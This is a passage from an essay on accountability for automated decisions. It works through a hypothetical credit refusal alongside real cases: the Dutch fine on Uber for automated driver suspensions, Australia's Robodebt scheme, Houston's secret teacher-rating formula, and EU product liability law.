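The definition is deliberately narrow. A lender that publishes its formula on a website is transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular examines the formula and the lender doesn't have to reply to anyone. Consulting customers before introducing a score doesn't count as accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and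 someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone, but they can report an agency to a parliament that can.

Applied to Ana's refusal, the definition leads to five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who answers? | The lender, the scoring company or whoever supplied the debt figure |
| To whom? | Ana, a data protection authority, a financial regulator or a court |
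| For what? | The debt figure, the four-point deduction, the cutoff or the lack of a check |
| By what standard? | Accuracy, data protection law, lending rules or the lender's own policy |
| With what consequences? | A corrected record, a loan, compensation or a fine |

Ana is a weak forum because she can ask questions and form a judgement but can't impose much of a consequence, so she depends on a regulator or court that can. These bodies apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A data protection authority will ask whether the debt figure was accurate, while a financial regulator may care more about whether the lender is taking too many risks. A lender could satisfy one and still have a poor answer for the other.

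The standard also depends on what the actor has to answer for. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes two old traditions of accountability. One is the audit of a steward's accounts, which are either accurate or not. The other comes from ancient Athens, where officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and people could disagree about what counted as good conduct. Ana's debt figure can be checked like the steward's accounts, since she either owes 6,000 euros or she doesn't. The lender has to justify the four-point deduction as the Athenian officials justified their conduct, and it may have no good argument for the deduction even if its records are perfect.

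Cranefield and Oren also report four kinds of remedy that people expect when a public service fails them: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and preventing it from happening again. In Ana's case, no single company can provide all four. Only the lender can give her the loan, but it can't remove the false debt from the records that other lenders use.

### Many hands and other barriers

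In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she identified four barriers:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for it.
- Bugs: developers shrug off errors as an unavoidable part of software.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software and profit from it without accepting liability for the harm it does.

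All large programs have bugs, but that does not excuse a fault that a simple check would catch, such as counting the same loan twice. Blaming the computer is an even weaker excuse, since somebody chose to use it. The other two barriers are harder to remove.

Bovens describes the problem of many hands in large organisations. Several people handle a decision before it takes effect, and people often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. The organisation's conduct then results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The same can happen with a scoring formula. The analyst who proposed the four-point deduction may have changed jobs years ago, and her successors may have kept it because it was already there.

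Suppose that Ana's debt really is 6,000 euros, that the scoring company chose the deduction, and that the lender chose the cutoff of 40. Without the deduction, she would have scored 38, and the lender would still have refused her. With the deduction, she scored 34, so she would also have failed if the cutoff had been 38. Each company can therefore truthfully say that changing its own choice alone would not have got her the loan, although changing both would have. Whether a company must answer for a decision therefore depends on whether it can defend what it contributed, as well as on whether the result would have been different without that contribution.

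Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with many hands:

- Hold the organisation as a whole to account.
- Start with the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally.
- Pick any member and make that person answer for everyone.
- Hold each person to account in proportion to what he or she did.

Picking any member to answer for the organisation is rarely fair, because it treats a clerk who entered figures like the director who ordered the policy. Dividing responsibility among individuals is the fairest method, but it requires evidence that an outsider seldom has. Ana can't find out which analyst proposed the deduction, and she shouldn't have to. It makes sense for her to hold the organisation to account and leave it to discipline its own staff. But Bovens had single organisations in mind, and three organisations contributed to Ana's refusal.

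### Tracing Ana's refusal

Suppose the scoring company buys its debt figures from a credit register, and that Ana's old bank sold her loan of 3,000 euros to another bank. Both banks reported the loan, the register passed on two entries, and the scoring company added them up.

The register answers first for the wrong debt figure, because it failed to detect that two entries described one loan. The scoring company shares the fault if both entries showed the same date and amount, because it could have checked for duplicates too. The scoring company also answers for the deduction, even if a training procedure found it, because the company chose the data, tested the result and decided to sell it. The lender answers for the cutoff, which reflects how many good borrowers the lender is willing to turn away to avoid one who won't repay. The scoring company may have recommended 40, but it can't make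 that choice for a lender.

The three organisations also differ in what they know, control and gain.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it controls | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit register (data supplier) | Who reported each debt, and when | The entries and the checks on them | Fees for its records |
| Scoring company (builder) | The formula, the data behind it and the test results | The formula and its updates | Fees from every lender that buys the score |
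| Lender (owner) | Its cutoff, and which borrowers repaid | Whether to use the score, where to set the cutoff and whether anyone reviews refusals | Interest on loans and lower staff costs |

The lender seems the right one to answer to Ana first, and for the whole decision, even though the scoring company knows more about the formula. The lender refused her, profits from lending by score, and can buy its scores elsewhere. It can also write conditions into its contracts, which Ana can't. Someone who buys a faulty kettle can return it to the shop without finding out which factory made the switch. In the same way, the lender should deal with Ana's complaint and then settle with its suppliers. This extends Bovens's idea of starting at the top of an organisation to a chain of organisations.

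However, the lender should not be the only one to answer for the decision. A small lender may have little influence over a large scoring company, and the same formula affects many people who are not that lender's customers. Suppose ten lenders buy the score, each for 20,000 applicants a year, and the deduction wrongly causes one application in 200 to be refused. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, but each lender sees at most 100 of them, and few of those applicants will complain. Only the scoring company and a regulator can notice the pattern. The scoring company should therefore answer directly to a regulator for the formula, and whoever keeps the register should answer for its entries.

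Ownership without liability undermines this arrangement. If the scoring company's contract excludes liability for errors, the company earns a fee on each of the 1,000 wrongful refusals and pays for none of them. Making it compensate people would give it a reason to look for mistakes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that responsibility involves more than who has to pay. For example, a company can compensate Ana without explaining anything to her.

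The AI Act divides the work similarly. The builder of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically and to allow people to oversee it. The owner must follow the builder's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and retain the logs it controls. For credit scoring, these duties now start in December 2027.

### Whether learning systems leave nobody responsible

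So far, the difficulty has been that too many people contributed to the decision. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do.

His starting point is that responsibility requires control. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. If someone burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects candles to explode. A machine that goes on learning while people use it upsets this arrangement, because no manual can set out what it will do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

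1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They lack that control if they can't predict or correct its behaviour.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Human supervision often can't fill the gap, because the machine has more information than the supervisor, works too fast, or does a job for which no expert is available.
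5. Nobody is therefore fairly responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay. Such a system has to learn by trying things out, so it will make mistakes. Matthias thinks society must find a new way to deal with these mistakes, because people won't give up machines that do what simpler ones can't.

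The argument has limited force against a lender. A credit model doesn't have to learn while it is in use. The scoring company can train and test it, leave it unchanged until the next version, and run it on any application to see what it will do. Lenders also have an alternative, since interpretable models often do nearly as well on this kind of data.

A more general reply is that people who can't control a particular result still decide whether to release a system, where to use it, and what happens when it goes wrong. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without warning buyers properly, but he treats this as a separate issue, even though it is most of what matters to someone in Ana's position. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error. That is true,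 but a lender that expects one refusal in 200 to be wrong can, and should, set up a procedure for finding and reversing those refusals, even if it doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

Another reply is that a machine has no right of its own to act. A lender that lets software refuse applicants is using its own freedom to choose its customers, and it remains responsible for how it uses that freedom.

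Accountability is also different from blame, and Matthias is most convincing about blame. If a carefully tested model refuses someone a loan for a reason that no one could have foreseen, perhaps no individual deserves blame. But under Bovens's definition, a regulator can require the lender to explain why it relied on the model, judge the answer, and order a change, whether or not anyone predicted the refusal.

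Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. It rarely misses a cancer but sometimes reports one that isn't there. If everyone knows its limits and the patients would otherwise have no diagnosis, it is hard to say who did wrong when a healthy person gets a false alarm. Society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes, and doing the same here may be the best answer.

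*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* finds that courts and the public continued to focus on human responsibility even as autopilot and cruise control took over more of the work. It argues that a legal crisis over driverless cars is therefore unlikely. This history suggests that people will usually find someone to hold responsible, but the worry is that they may choose whoever happened to be nearest.

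### Records that let someone reconstruct the decision

To hold the right organisation to account, a forum has to establish what happened. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. With a language model, the instructions it received and the documents it looked up may also be missing.

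For Ana's refusal, a forum would need at least these records:

| Record | Who probably has it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and date | Credit register and scoring company | Whether the debt figure was wrong, and where the error began |
| The exact version of the formula | Scoring company | Whether today's formula is the one that scored her |
| The cutoff, and any change made to the score afterwards | Lender or its software supplier | Why her score led to a refusal |
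| Who looked at the case, what they saw and what they changed | Lender | Whether a person made the decision |
| The explanation sent to her | Lender | Whether it matched the other records |

Suppose the lender refused Ana in June and kept only her details, her score of 34 and the result. In September the scoring company reduces the deduction from four points to two. An auditor who enters the same details in October gets 36. Without a record of which version of the formula the lender used, the auditor can't tell whether the company changed the formula, the lender altered the score, or someone made a mistake in June. Piernot adds that even an unchanged model can behave differently when the data and software around it change.

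A fairly cheap remedy would be for the scoring company to attach a receipt to every score, giving the version number, the inputs and the time, and to agree to keep old versions working. The lender could store the receipt without being able to read the formula. If Ana complained, both companies would know exactly what to rerun.

Cranefield and Oren note that anyone who expects to give an account later may have to decide beforehand what information to preserve. Owners also have to decide how long to preserve it. The AI Act requires owners to keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, but CK's dispute over a phone contract lasted more than five years. Keeping personal data forever would create a privacy problem. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records until the time for a complaint has passed, and longer if someone has complained.

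AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make it harder to identify who must answer for a decision. Recent proposals for managing agents list auditability and legibility as separate principles. An auditable agent leaves enough evidence for someone to reconstruct what it did, while a legible one acts in ways a person can understand.

An owner may have a complete log of a decision but no clear explanation of it, or the reverse. Suppose a lender's agent searches two databases for Ana's debts, finds 3,000 euros in one and 6,000 in the other, requests a score based on the higher figure, and writes the refusal letter. A complete log might contain 400 entries and allow an auditor to replay every step, yet not show why the agent preferred 6,000. A one-paragraph summary might be easy to follow but omit the 3,000 figure. An owner that can supply only one of these has met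 only part of the requirement. The log is probably harder to replace, because nobody can recover a step that was never recorded.

Cranefield and Oren would go further and build agents that demand and give each other accounts of their conduct. This could help a lender's software quickly find out where the scoring company's software got a figure. Both companies would still be responsible, because penalizing a program does nothing for Ana, and only a company can pay her or change its policy.

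### The Uber fine

The largest European case about automated decisions so far began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers in France. According to CNIL's own account, *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told drivers, its transfers of their data outside the European Union, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

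It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million euros in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros over the automated decisions, for incidents between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's systems monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. As Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber suspended drivers when its software flagged them as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings also led to suspensions and, in the authority's view, sometimes to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, explains that the authority therefore saw a suspension as more than a change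 to an account.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber violated Article 22 of the GDPR by making fully automated decisions about drivers, and Article 13 by not telling them enough about those decisions. The board adds that Uber has stopped both violations.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently removed such drivers without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent removal. The last claim contradicts the authority's findings. Uber also said that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes a company statement that Uber's current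 policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension.

The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year of the period and one of the two grounds, leaving out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can also matter a great deal to someone who has to pay rent at the end of the week. But Uber has a point that the size of the fine has little to do with the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, while the maximum is 4%.

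No court has given a final ruling, so the result may change. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies. The law may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set conditions for automated decisions instead of giving individuals a right against them. According to PPC Land, the authority would have had to analyse the case differently under that text.

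In Bovens's terms, the authority held the organisation to account, fining Uber's Dutch company and its American parent without having to find the engineer who set the threshold for a suspicious detour. That made the case simpler than Ana's, where three unrelated companies could blame each other. The fine still came about six years after the complaint, and it doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

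### When a human reviewer decides

Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said a person should have looked at these decisions first. Whether that would have helped the drivers depends on what that person could have done. According to PPC Land, the authority argued in a 2025 draft on human intervention that reviewers must be able to overrule the software and must do so when the case calls for it.

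Suppose a platform employs one reviewer to check 300 cases of suspected driver fraud a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. Her screen shows the words "unnecessary detour" and a button to confirm the suspension, but not the road closure that forced the driver to leave the planned route. She confirms it, and the driver loses a week's income. The platform can now say that a person made the decision, and if the case becomes embarrassing, it can discipline her.

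Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the energy of a crash. According to AIhub, the person in this position absorbs both blame and work. If the reviewer corrects 30 wrong flags a day, drivers complain less, and the software appears more reliable than it is. Her manager may then conclude that the platform no longer needs her. An owner should therefore record every correction as a software error.

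The reviewer's incentives matter as much as her powers. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people become more cautious when they know they may have to account for their actions. For a reviewer, the cautious choice depends on which mistakes her employer notices. Her employer can trace the mistake to her if she reinstates a driver who goes on to cheat, but may not notice if she confirms the suspension of an honest driver, who may leave to work for someone else. Under those conditions, holding her to account more strictly would make her agree with the software more often.

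An outsider can check several things to find out whether a reviewer is deciding:

- whether she sees the evidence behind the flag and the affected person's own account
- how much time she has for each case
- whether her decision takes effect without a manager's approval, and whether disagreeing with the software counts against her
- how often she overrules it, and whether she does so in the right cases.

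A reviewer's rate of disagreement with the software can mislead by itself. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, a careful reviewer will overrule it in only about 1% of cases, but a careless one might too. The owner can learn more by adding decisions known to be wrong to the reviewer's pile, without telling her which they are. If she confirms 48 out of 50 suspensions of drivers who did nothing wrong, she isn't deciding anything, even if that is formally her job.

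In that case, the owner should answer for the result because it designed the reviewer's job, and the reviewer should answer only for what she could have noticed and changed. The same holds for an employee of Ana's lender who has to confirm each refusal. If she sees a score of 34 and a cutoff of 40, but not the two identical loans behind the score, she can't catch the mistake, and the lender can't reasonably blame her for it.

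## Whether accountability is possible without intelligibility, and the reverse

An employee who can't see what went into a score has a fair excuse for missing a mistake in it. An organisation might similarly claim that nobody can hold it to account for a result that nobody understands. Floridi and Cowls give this claim some support, because they hold that knowing whom to hold accountable for a serious harm requires an adequate understanding of why it happened. If they are right, an opaque system protects the people who use it from being held accountable.

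The claim that accountability requires intelligibility is false if someone can be made to answer for a result even though nobody understands how the system reached it. A system that everyone understands but nobody answers for would not disprove the claim, but it would show that understanding is not enough for accountability. Australia's Robodebt scheme comes close to being such a system.

### Robodebt

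The Australian government used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed benefit overpayments. The scheme ran on fixed rules, not a trained model. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, from iTnews, quotes the official inquiry's description of the automation as "extremely rigid". Because the software spread yearly income evenly across fortnights, anyone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have cheated. The agency then asked the person to prove that they had reported their income correctly, sometimes with payslips from as early as 2010, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

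According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government demanded at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each, without a proper legal basis. It collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that she says he didn't owe.

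By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017 but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it complied with the law. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. For almost three years, then, the government kept using a rule that was simple and public.

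The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, uncovered much of the reason. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises the Royal Commission's findings. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the social services department's advice that it was unlawful. Two years later, the Ombudsman received a false account of why the department had changed its position. Cabinet could easily have understood averaging if the proposal had described it. The Ombudsman already knew how averaging worked but needed to know what officials had been told about its legality, which no explanation of the software would have revealed.

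The rule can be explained in one sentence, but to establish who had known what, the Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and the government produced more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The judge in the 2021 class action did not have most of this evidence. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that little in the material suggested they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation.

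The government had already refunded most of the money it had collected when it agreed, in the 2021 settlement, to pay another 112 million dollars, including legal costs, without admitting liability. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share it, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, an average of 3,800 dollars each. Those who ask for an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

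Individuals have faced much less accountability. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corruption. It didn't refer the two it found corrupt to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during its investigation can't be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

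Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations ask for explanations in plain language. One of them also asks the government to publish the rules behind automated decisions so that experts can examine them, and to give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed. Far more concern legal advice, record-keeping and the duties of officials. The Royal Commission also wanted important first-instance tribunal rulings on benefits published. If a ruling stays unpublished, the person who won the appeal has her own debt cancelled, but the agency can go on applying the same rule to everyone else. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that, more than three years later, a private member's bill proposed compulsory transparency, human oversight and review rights for automated government decisions.

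### Houston's teacher ratings

Houston's school district had the opposite problem. From 2011 it rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how a score became a rating. The district used

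teacher gain index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error of the score

where the standard error measures how uncertain the score is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. A score of −4 with a standard error of 1.99 gives −2.01, while the same score with a standard error of 2.01 gives −1.99, so a trivial difference could change the rating. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

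SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district didn't audit the scores or pay anyone else to. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce the scores, even with much more access than a teacher would get. When the district learned of a mistake, it wouldn't promptly correct it, because changing one score meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

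The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 the judge allowed them to proceed with their main claim, that the district was denying them due process. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. The controllers had a right to test the evidence themselves, and he thought the teachers did too. The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, much as the Wisconsin court had said of Eric Loomis's COMPAS score. The judge found the district's argument impossible to believe, given its goal for removing teachers.

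The judge could reach this conclusion without understanding the formula, because he needed to know only that the district was using it to end careers and that nobody outside SAS could check it. He let SAS keep the formula secret, writing that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

This counts against a strict reading of Floridi and Cowls, but the evidence is limited because the judge was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, and no trial followed. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the two sides settled that October. The district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). In an American Federation of Teachers press release,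 the union said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. He answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that may achieve little. A district could therefore use a poor measure of teaching, but its legal position was much weaker if teachers had no way to check the measure.

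Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher whom the system had rated ineffective, welcomed the settlement. Its reported terms required the district to stop using the formula, but gave him no way to find out whether SAS had calculated his rating correctly from his pupils' results.

### Compensation without an explanation

European law now lets some people obtain compensation even when no expert can explain what went wrong. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, treats AI developers as manufacturers, and makes them liable for defects even if they weren't careless.

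Suppose an insulin pump uses a trained model to set doses, and a patient ends up in hospital after an overdose. The manufacturer hands over its records, but independent experts still can't work out why the model chose that dose. Normally the patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10(4), however, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows two things:

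- Proving it is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex.
- It is likely that the pump was defective, that a defect caused the overdose, or both, depending on what she wants the court to presume.

She might meet the second condition by showing that the same version of the software had overdosed several other patients in similar circumstances. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but it may struggle if it can't explain the dose either. The court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. These rules make opacity a risk for the company that built the model, which gives it a reason to make the model easier to explain.

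Other provisions remove excuses that companies have used. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person, and if several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them. The European Union also answers Matthias's worry about machines that learn. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

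A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Companies with opaque models will be tempted to use this defense, but it shouldn't help them much if testing would have revealed the overdoses, because a company can discover a defect without being able to explain it.

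The greater limit is that the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the person doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it largely excludes the decisions that most often restrict people's autonomy. Ana can't use it against the scoring company over a refused loan, and a teacher couldn't use it over a lost job.

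Even when a manufacturer has to compensate a patient, payment is only part of accountability as Bovens defines it. The manufacturer faces a consequence without having to justify its conduct, and the patient may go home with the same model of pump.

### Proof without disclosure

The Houston judge defined an accurate score narrowly, as one that SAS had calculated by its own method, from the right data, with working software. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to prove something close to this narrow kind of accuracy without revealing the method.

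"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether its owner ran it, and publication may expose secrets or help people game the system. The paper instead recommends that the owner prove "procedural regularity", which means roughly that it fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody.

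One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes

c = H(rules, key)

where the key is a secret random number and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can read the rules from c. But if the owner later changes them, the new version won't produce the same c.

The other main tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a standard example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. Someone who can see the colours will always be right, while someone guessing has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident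 that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

Ana's scoring company could use both tools. In January it publishes a commitment to its formula. In June it shows her the details it has recorded about her, gives her a score of 34, and attaches a proof that the January formula produces 34 from those details. Her computer checks the proof without learning the formula. If she sues, a court can order the company to reveal the formula, and the commitment prevents the company from substituting a more lenient one.

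This would protect Ana against a company that secretly treated her differently from other applicants. It would also show her the recorded debt of 6,000 euros, so she could find the error in her file. But she would not learn that the four-point deduction exists, let alone whether it is fair. In Houston, such proofs could have shown that SAS followed its own method. Someone would still have had to check the test data, because each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. Producing the proofs also takes far more computing than producing the scores.

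Robodebt shows the main weakness of proving that a system applied the same rule to everyone. Its software did apply the same averaging rule to everyone, so the government could have attached a valid proof to every unlawful demand. Kroll and colleagues would also let a system's owners prove that its rules have particular properties, such as ignoring a person's race. Somebody still has to decide which properties the law requires and act when a system lacks them.

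### Seeing inside a system without power over it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system lets people control it. If nobody has to respond to what outsiders find, disclosure may change nothing. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important facts are hard to find. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions that keep a system going, as well as its inner workings.

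Robodebt supports them, because in 2018 someone with a debt notice could understand averaging perfectly and still have to choose between searching for old payslips and paying. She lacked a person or body that could make the government stop. The class action supplied some of that power, but the Federal Court of Australia thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case without a law firm that agreed to go unpaid if it lost.

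Understanding is still useful without power. Critics could attack averaging as early as 2016 because it was easy to follow. If the government had used a neural network to estimate each person's income, critics might have needed years just to show that the estimates were wrong.

### How much a court or regulator has to understand

Floridi and Cowls write only that an "adequate" understanding is necessary, and what is adequate depends on what someone has to answer for.

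| What someone must answer for | What a court or regulator must understand | Must it know how the system works? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for an injury | That a defect is likely and probably caused the injury | No |
| Applying the same rules to everyone | That an audit or proof is sound | No |
| The choice to rely on the system | What the owner knew and whether anyone could check the results | No |
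| The fairness and legality of the rule | The rule and the reasons for it | Yes, at least in outline |
| Preventing the same error | What caused it | Usually, unless the owner stops using the system |

Opacity is therefore not a general excuse. A lender that can't explain its score can still answer for having bought it, and may have to defend not understanding it. The link that Floridi and Cowls assert between intelligibility and accountability does hold when someone wants the owner to justify a particular rule or repair a fault, which is also what an affected person is most likely to want. Fining the lender does little for Ana if the formula keeps taking four points from her.

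### Whether one principle should contain both demands

Floridi and Cowls combine intelligibility and accountability in a fifth principle, explicability, which they add to the four from medical ethics. Frank Ursin and colleagues, who studied AI in radiology, consider the original four enough. In their view, the duties to do good and avoid harm already require doctors to explain their reasoning and developers to build systems that people can oversee. Respect for autonomy requires an honest exchange with the patient, and justice requires that patients can understand and appeal against decisions. João Cortese and colleagues add that if explicability matters only because it serves other principles, it isn't a principle itself.

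In a 2023 defense of the fifth principle, Adams discusses a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They died less often in the hospital records, but only because doctors had given them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send home the patients who most needed treatment. Adams argues that a doctor would act wrongly by using such a model, even after correcting this mistake, if she knew it could contain other mistakes that nobody could see.

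That seems true, but Ursin and colleagues could reply that taking such a risk with patients already violates the duty to avoid harm. Adams's better argument is that ethical principles don't all have to state ultimate aims. Some can connect general theories to practical decisions. Medical ethicists have proposed others of this kind, such as Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle", under which doctors should look for ways to avoid conflicts between the other four. A principle about how to apply the rest can be useful even if it has no purpose without them.

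Critics also object that much ordinary medicine would violate a fifth principle, since doctors often can't say how they reached a diagnosis. Adams answers that other people can often find the reasons in a doctor's training and the norms of the profession, so the explanation doesn't have to come from the doctor. This answer works better for routine diagnoses than for an unusual hunch, which may not follow any norm.

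Much of this dispute is about the word "principle", and a hospital would have nearly the same duties whichever side won. For someone who has to apply the requirement, it matters more whether intelligibility and accountability stay separate demands. Michele Loi and colleagues separate them better than either side does, by proposing to add control, transparency and accountability to the original four principles. Seven principles are harder to remember than five, but an organisation can't use success on one demand to hide failure on the other.

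Intelligibility lets a person find out whether a decision about her was right, and it helps whoever has to repair the system see what to fix. Accountability means someone has to respond to what she finds, or pay compensation even if she finds nothing. Houston's school district could have named an official to answer for every rating, and Santos still couldn't have checked his. The Australian government could have printed the averaging rule on every debt notice without giving anyone the power to stop its use.

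## What to do when no adequate explanation can be given

Houston's school district ended its dispute with the teachers by giving up a score that nobody outside SAS could check. Robbins would go further and keep machine learning away from every decision that needs an explanation. The argument is a dilemma, which Robbins calls a catch-22 after Joseph Heller's novel, where a pilot can stop flying missions if he is insane, but asking to stop proves that he is sane. It runs roughly like this:

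1. If a decision needs an explanation, someone has to check whether the considerations behind it were acceptable.
2. To do that, they must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If they know that, a programmer can write those considerations into fixed rules.
4. Anyone can read the reasons for a decision directly from fixed rules, so the owner doesn't need machine learning.
5. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, nobody can use the explanation to accept or reject the decision.
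6. Either way, machine learning should not make decisions that need explanations.

Robbins imagines a lender that has spent millions on making its model explainable. The model refuses one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and an employee rejects the decision. It approves another because she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent, which seems reasonable. But an employee who can tell the good explanation from the bad one already knows what a loan should depend on, so the lender could have written those criteria down and saved its money. By contrast, there is no agreed list of what should count in the brushstrokes of a modern painting, so explaining a model's decision about them would give nobody grounds for rejecting it.

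### Knowing what may count and knowing the rule

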